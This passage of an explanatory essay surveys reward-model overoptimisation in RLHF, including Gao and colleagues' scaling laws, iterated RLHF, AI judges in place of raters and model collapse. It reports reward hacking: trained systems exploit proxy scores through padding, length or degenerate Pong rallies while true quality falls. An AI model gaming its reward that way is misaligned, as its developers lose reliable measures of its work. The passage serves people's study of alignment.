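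Christiano and colleagues normally kept collecting comparisons as the software improved. To see whether this mattered, they also ran a version that used only comparisons from the beginning of training, and it did badly. In Pong, the software sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same moves. Early in training, the software loses many points and wins few, so the reward model probably learned much more about losing than about winning from those clips.

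This test used automatic labels based on the game's real score, so the raters were not at fault. Every label was correct when the reward model learned from it, just as every death rate in the invented hospital's records was correct.

### Measuring overoptimisation

Training against a reward model for too long can make outputs worse while their scores keep rising, an effect called overoptimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the number of comparisons they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and called its score the gold score. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers from a language model, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels.

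They then used each small reward model to improve the language model's answers. One method was reinforcement learning, which retrains the language model to earn higher scores. The other, best-of-n, generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. For both, Gao and colleagues measured how far the outputs had moved from the original ones, using a standard quantity called the KL divergence. For best-of-n it is about

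KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed these curves:

Best-of-n: d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The first term, α, is the initial rate of improvement, and β determines how quickly the improvement turns into a loss. Suppose α is 0.8 and β is 0.2 for best-of-n, and the small reward model's own score rises by 0.9 for each unit of d. These values are invented, but they give a curve of the right shape.

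| Answers to choose from | d | Small reward model's score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 1.07 | 0.67 |
| 148 | 2.00 | 1.80 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 2.19 | 0.76 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 2.85 | 0.53 |

The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), which is 2 here. A developer who chose from 60,000 answers instead of 148 would do 400 times as much work for a worse result, and could not tell from the reward model's score that the result was worse.

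Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it still fitted when they tested it on up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores and less overoptimisation. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance.

Random error in the reward model cannot explain the falling part of the curve. If the model's score were the true score plus independent noise, picking high scores would select partly for noise. With a noise variance one third of the true score's variance, an answer rated 4 points above the mean would be expected to be only 3 points above it, but higher-scoring answers would still be better on average. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to outputs outside the range of the training data. For example, longer answers may have been better in every comparison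 the reward model learned from, so it keeps rewarding length after extra length stops helping.

### More labels and fresher labels

The effect also occurs without a separate reward model. Some newer methods train the language model directly on the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the results of these methods also rise and then fall, following the same curve that Gao and colleagues fitted for reinforcement learning. Correcting for answer length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

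Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured how much additional labels help. A "gold" reward model with 70 billion parameters stood in for human raters and labelled up to 300,000 pairs of answers. Smaller reward models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, learned from these labels and then chose among as many as 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. The best gold score they reached rose extremely slowly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of labels.

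In their theory, the improvement over the original system cannot exceed

σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread of true quality among answers, K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If 2pM is 1,000, the labels limit the improvement to about 3.7σ. With a thousand times as many labels, the limit is about 5.3σ, only 41% higher. The formula also suggests how far to optimise, because once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the original system brings no benefit and risks overoptimisation.

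The exact form of the curve is less certain. For the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well, explaining 99.0% of the variation compared with 99.2%. The returns to additional labels diminish sharply under either form. The experiment also involved only selecting among existing answers, not retraining the language model.

All of those labels described answers from the original system, like the extra labels on the teacher's own situations in the robot experiment. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) instead labelled the improved system's outputs and fitted a new reward model to those labels. In each of four rounds, they collected preferences on 1,000 instructions, again using a reward model, this one with 7 billion parameters, in place of people.

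After one round, heavy optimisation drove the gold score below zero. After four rounds, the score stayed positive even far from the starting point. Training the reward model on the labels from all four rounds worked best, partly because it had four times as many labels. But a version trained on only the newest labels, and so on no more data than the first round, also avoided the collapse, so the freshness of the labels helped as well as their number.

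Fresh labels did not undo all the damage from overoptimisation. Wolf and colleagues got the best results by resetting the language model to its original state each round and training it again with the new reward model. When they instead continued from the latest version, the model could not recover from overoptimisation in the early rounds, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth round. Even with resetting, the gains shrank after three rounds and some overoptimisation remained.

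Gao and colleagues had used a calculation to predict that adding more training stages would bring diminishing gains. If a developer covers the same total distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the gold score rises by βd log k, so going from one stage to two helps as much as going from two to four. The calculation assumes that each new reward model is as good as the first.

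### AI judges in place of people

Many developers now also have an AI model make the comparisons, so that no person sees most of the outputs. The reward model may then misjudge what the AI judge would prefer, and the AI judge may prefer something people would not. The experiments by Gao, Wolf, Aouad and their colleagues measure only the first of these errors, because they all treat an AI judge's verdict as the truth. Their results therefore apply directly to training with AI feedback, but do not show how well such training serves people.

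AI labels are cheap enough to collect in every round, so a developer can keep the reward model close to the AI judge. But more labels from the judge will not correct the judge's own mistakes. Gao and colleagues also warn that reward models may make similar errors. If so, a small model can agree closely with a large one on answers that people would dislike.

The kind of disagreement matters as well as the amount. When Aouad and colleagues added random noise that reversed about a third of the labels, the best gold score still grew with the number of labels in much the same way. Random errors tend to cancel out over many comparisons, whereas training will push a model toward something people dislike if the judge consistently prefers it.

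Suppose an AI judge agrees with human raters on 95% of ordinary pairs of answers, but on only 40% of pairs in which one answer is padded with useless detail. If 10% of the original system's pairs include a padded answer, overall agreement is about 90%, which seems high enough to replace the raters with the judge. Training the system against the judge then rewards padding, so padded answers become more common. Once 80% of pairs include one, agreement falls to 51%, about the same as tossing a coin, even though the judge has not changed.

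Christiano and colleagues compared labels from human raters with automatic labels, which came from each task's built-in score, not an AI model. On the robot tasks, human labels ranged from half as useful as the automatic ones to equally useful, with one exception. On most Atari games, they did about as well as the automatic labels or slightly worse. Human labels did better in two cases where people could reward progress that the score mostly missed. In a driving game, raters favoured any progress towards overtaking another car, and with a four-legged robot, they followed an instruction to prefer it standing upright. Human labels did worse in Q\*bert, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing. An automatic judge may therefore be more consistent than people and still miss things they would notice.

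### Models trained on their own text

AI systems can also replace people as the source of training text. Each new model then learns partly from earlier models' output, and the models may get worse from one generation to the next, a decline researchers call model collapse.

A model trained on its predecessor's output can lose variety. Suppose a model learns only the average length of sentences and how much the lengths vary. The first version learns from 100 human sentences, the second from 100 sentences written by the first, and so on. With 100 sentences, the standard maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is 1% too low on average. The errors compound, so after 100 versions the average variance is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, of the original, and very long and very short sentences have almost disappeared.

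If each version learns from all the earlier sentences, including the 100 human ones, the kth version's error is only 1/k² as large as the first one's, because 100 new sentences hardly change a large pool. The average variance never falls below about 98% of the original, even as the human share of the data shrinks toward zero.

Experiments with real models support this. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes 2024 work in which Gerstgrasser and colleagues added generated data to the original human data instead of replacing it. This limited the drift in transformers (the type of model behind most chatbots) and in two kinds of model that can generate images. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) cites other work from 2024 in which regularly adding new human data also prevented collapse. However, *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that some models collapse severely even when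 all the old data remain.

Other researchers are much more pessimistic. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), even a small share of generated data can cause collapse, and recovery is then nearly impossible. *Context Collapse* cites a proof that a share of 0.1% can stop a model from improving with more data.

Much of this disagreement is about what counts as collapse. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines it as a model doing much worse than it would have with the same amount of natural data. A model that stops improving could meet that definition without getting worse from one generation to the next. *Position* (2025), which disputes the stronger claims, argues that a model's error will probably not grow without limit if developers keep their old data. It adds that the leading AI companies already have large stores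 of text from before AI writing was common.

The claim that recovery is nearly impossible also seems too strong for a developer with human data in reserve. In Hardt's analysis, which ignores sampling error, a steady share of fresh human text closes a fixed proportion of the remaining gap between the model and human writing each round, as the remaining teachers' grades did in the essay example. Keeping all the old text in the training pool protects well against decline, but the generated text in it slows the recovery of a model that has already declined. If each round adds equal amounts of human and generated text to the pool, the gap shrinks only in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of rounds.

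Using a reward model to filter the generated text helps for a while. In *Spend Wisely* (2025), models that trained repeatedly on a fixed amount of their own filtered output improved at first and then got worse. Models generally improved more steadily when the amount increased each round, though some of these also declined after very long training.

### How far the comparison with clinics and lenders goes

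The pneumonia models and the early Pong reward model were both accurate about the cases the old practice had produced, but neither could be trusted once that practice changed. The Lucas critique applies too, because an answer's length may stop indicating quality once a system writes long answers to raise its score.

A developer can correct the mistake much more easily than hospitals and lenders, which often have no acceptable way to get the outcomes missing from their records. A rater can judge any answer the system writes, including one the reward model rejected, so selective labels are a problem only if the developer stops asking raters. Labels for simple tasks are also cheap. Christiano and colleagues estimated in 2017 that 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 at the American minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing. Expert judgement of long or difficult work would cost far more.

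A reward model's score also doesn't affect whether an answer is good, whereas a prediction of death can help cause the death. New human ratings can therefore expose a reward model's mistakes, provided they come from people. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* cites evidence that people paid online to label data sometimes have an AI do it, so a developer paying for new human ratings may unknowingly get another model's.

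In another respect, the developer's position is worse. People who change their behaviour to suit a scoring rule, as in the Kenyan phone experiment, have to spend time or money to do it. An AI system in training faces no such deterrent, and the purpose of the training is to raise its score. Developers can add one by penalising the system for moving away from its original outputs. When Gao and colleagues tried this, it worked much like stopping the training early. It limited overoptimisation, but the gold score at any given distance from the original system was no better than without the penalty.
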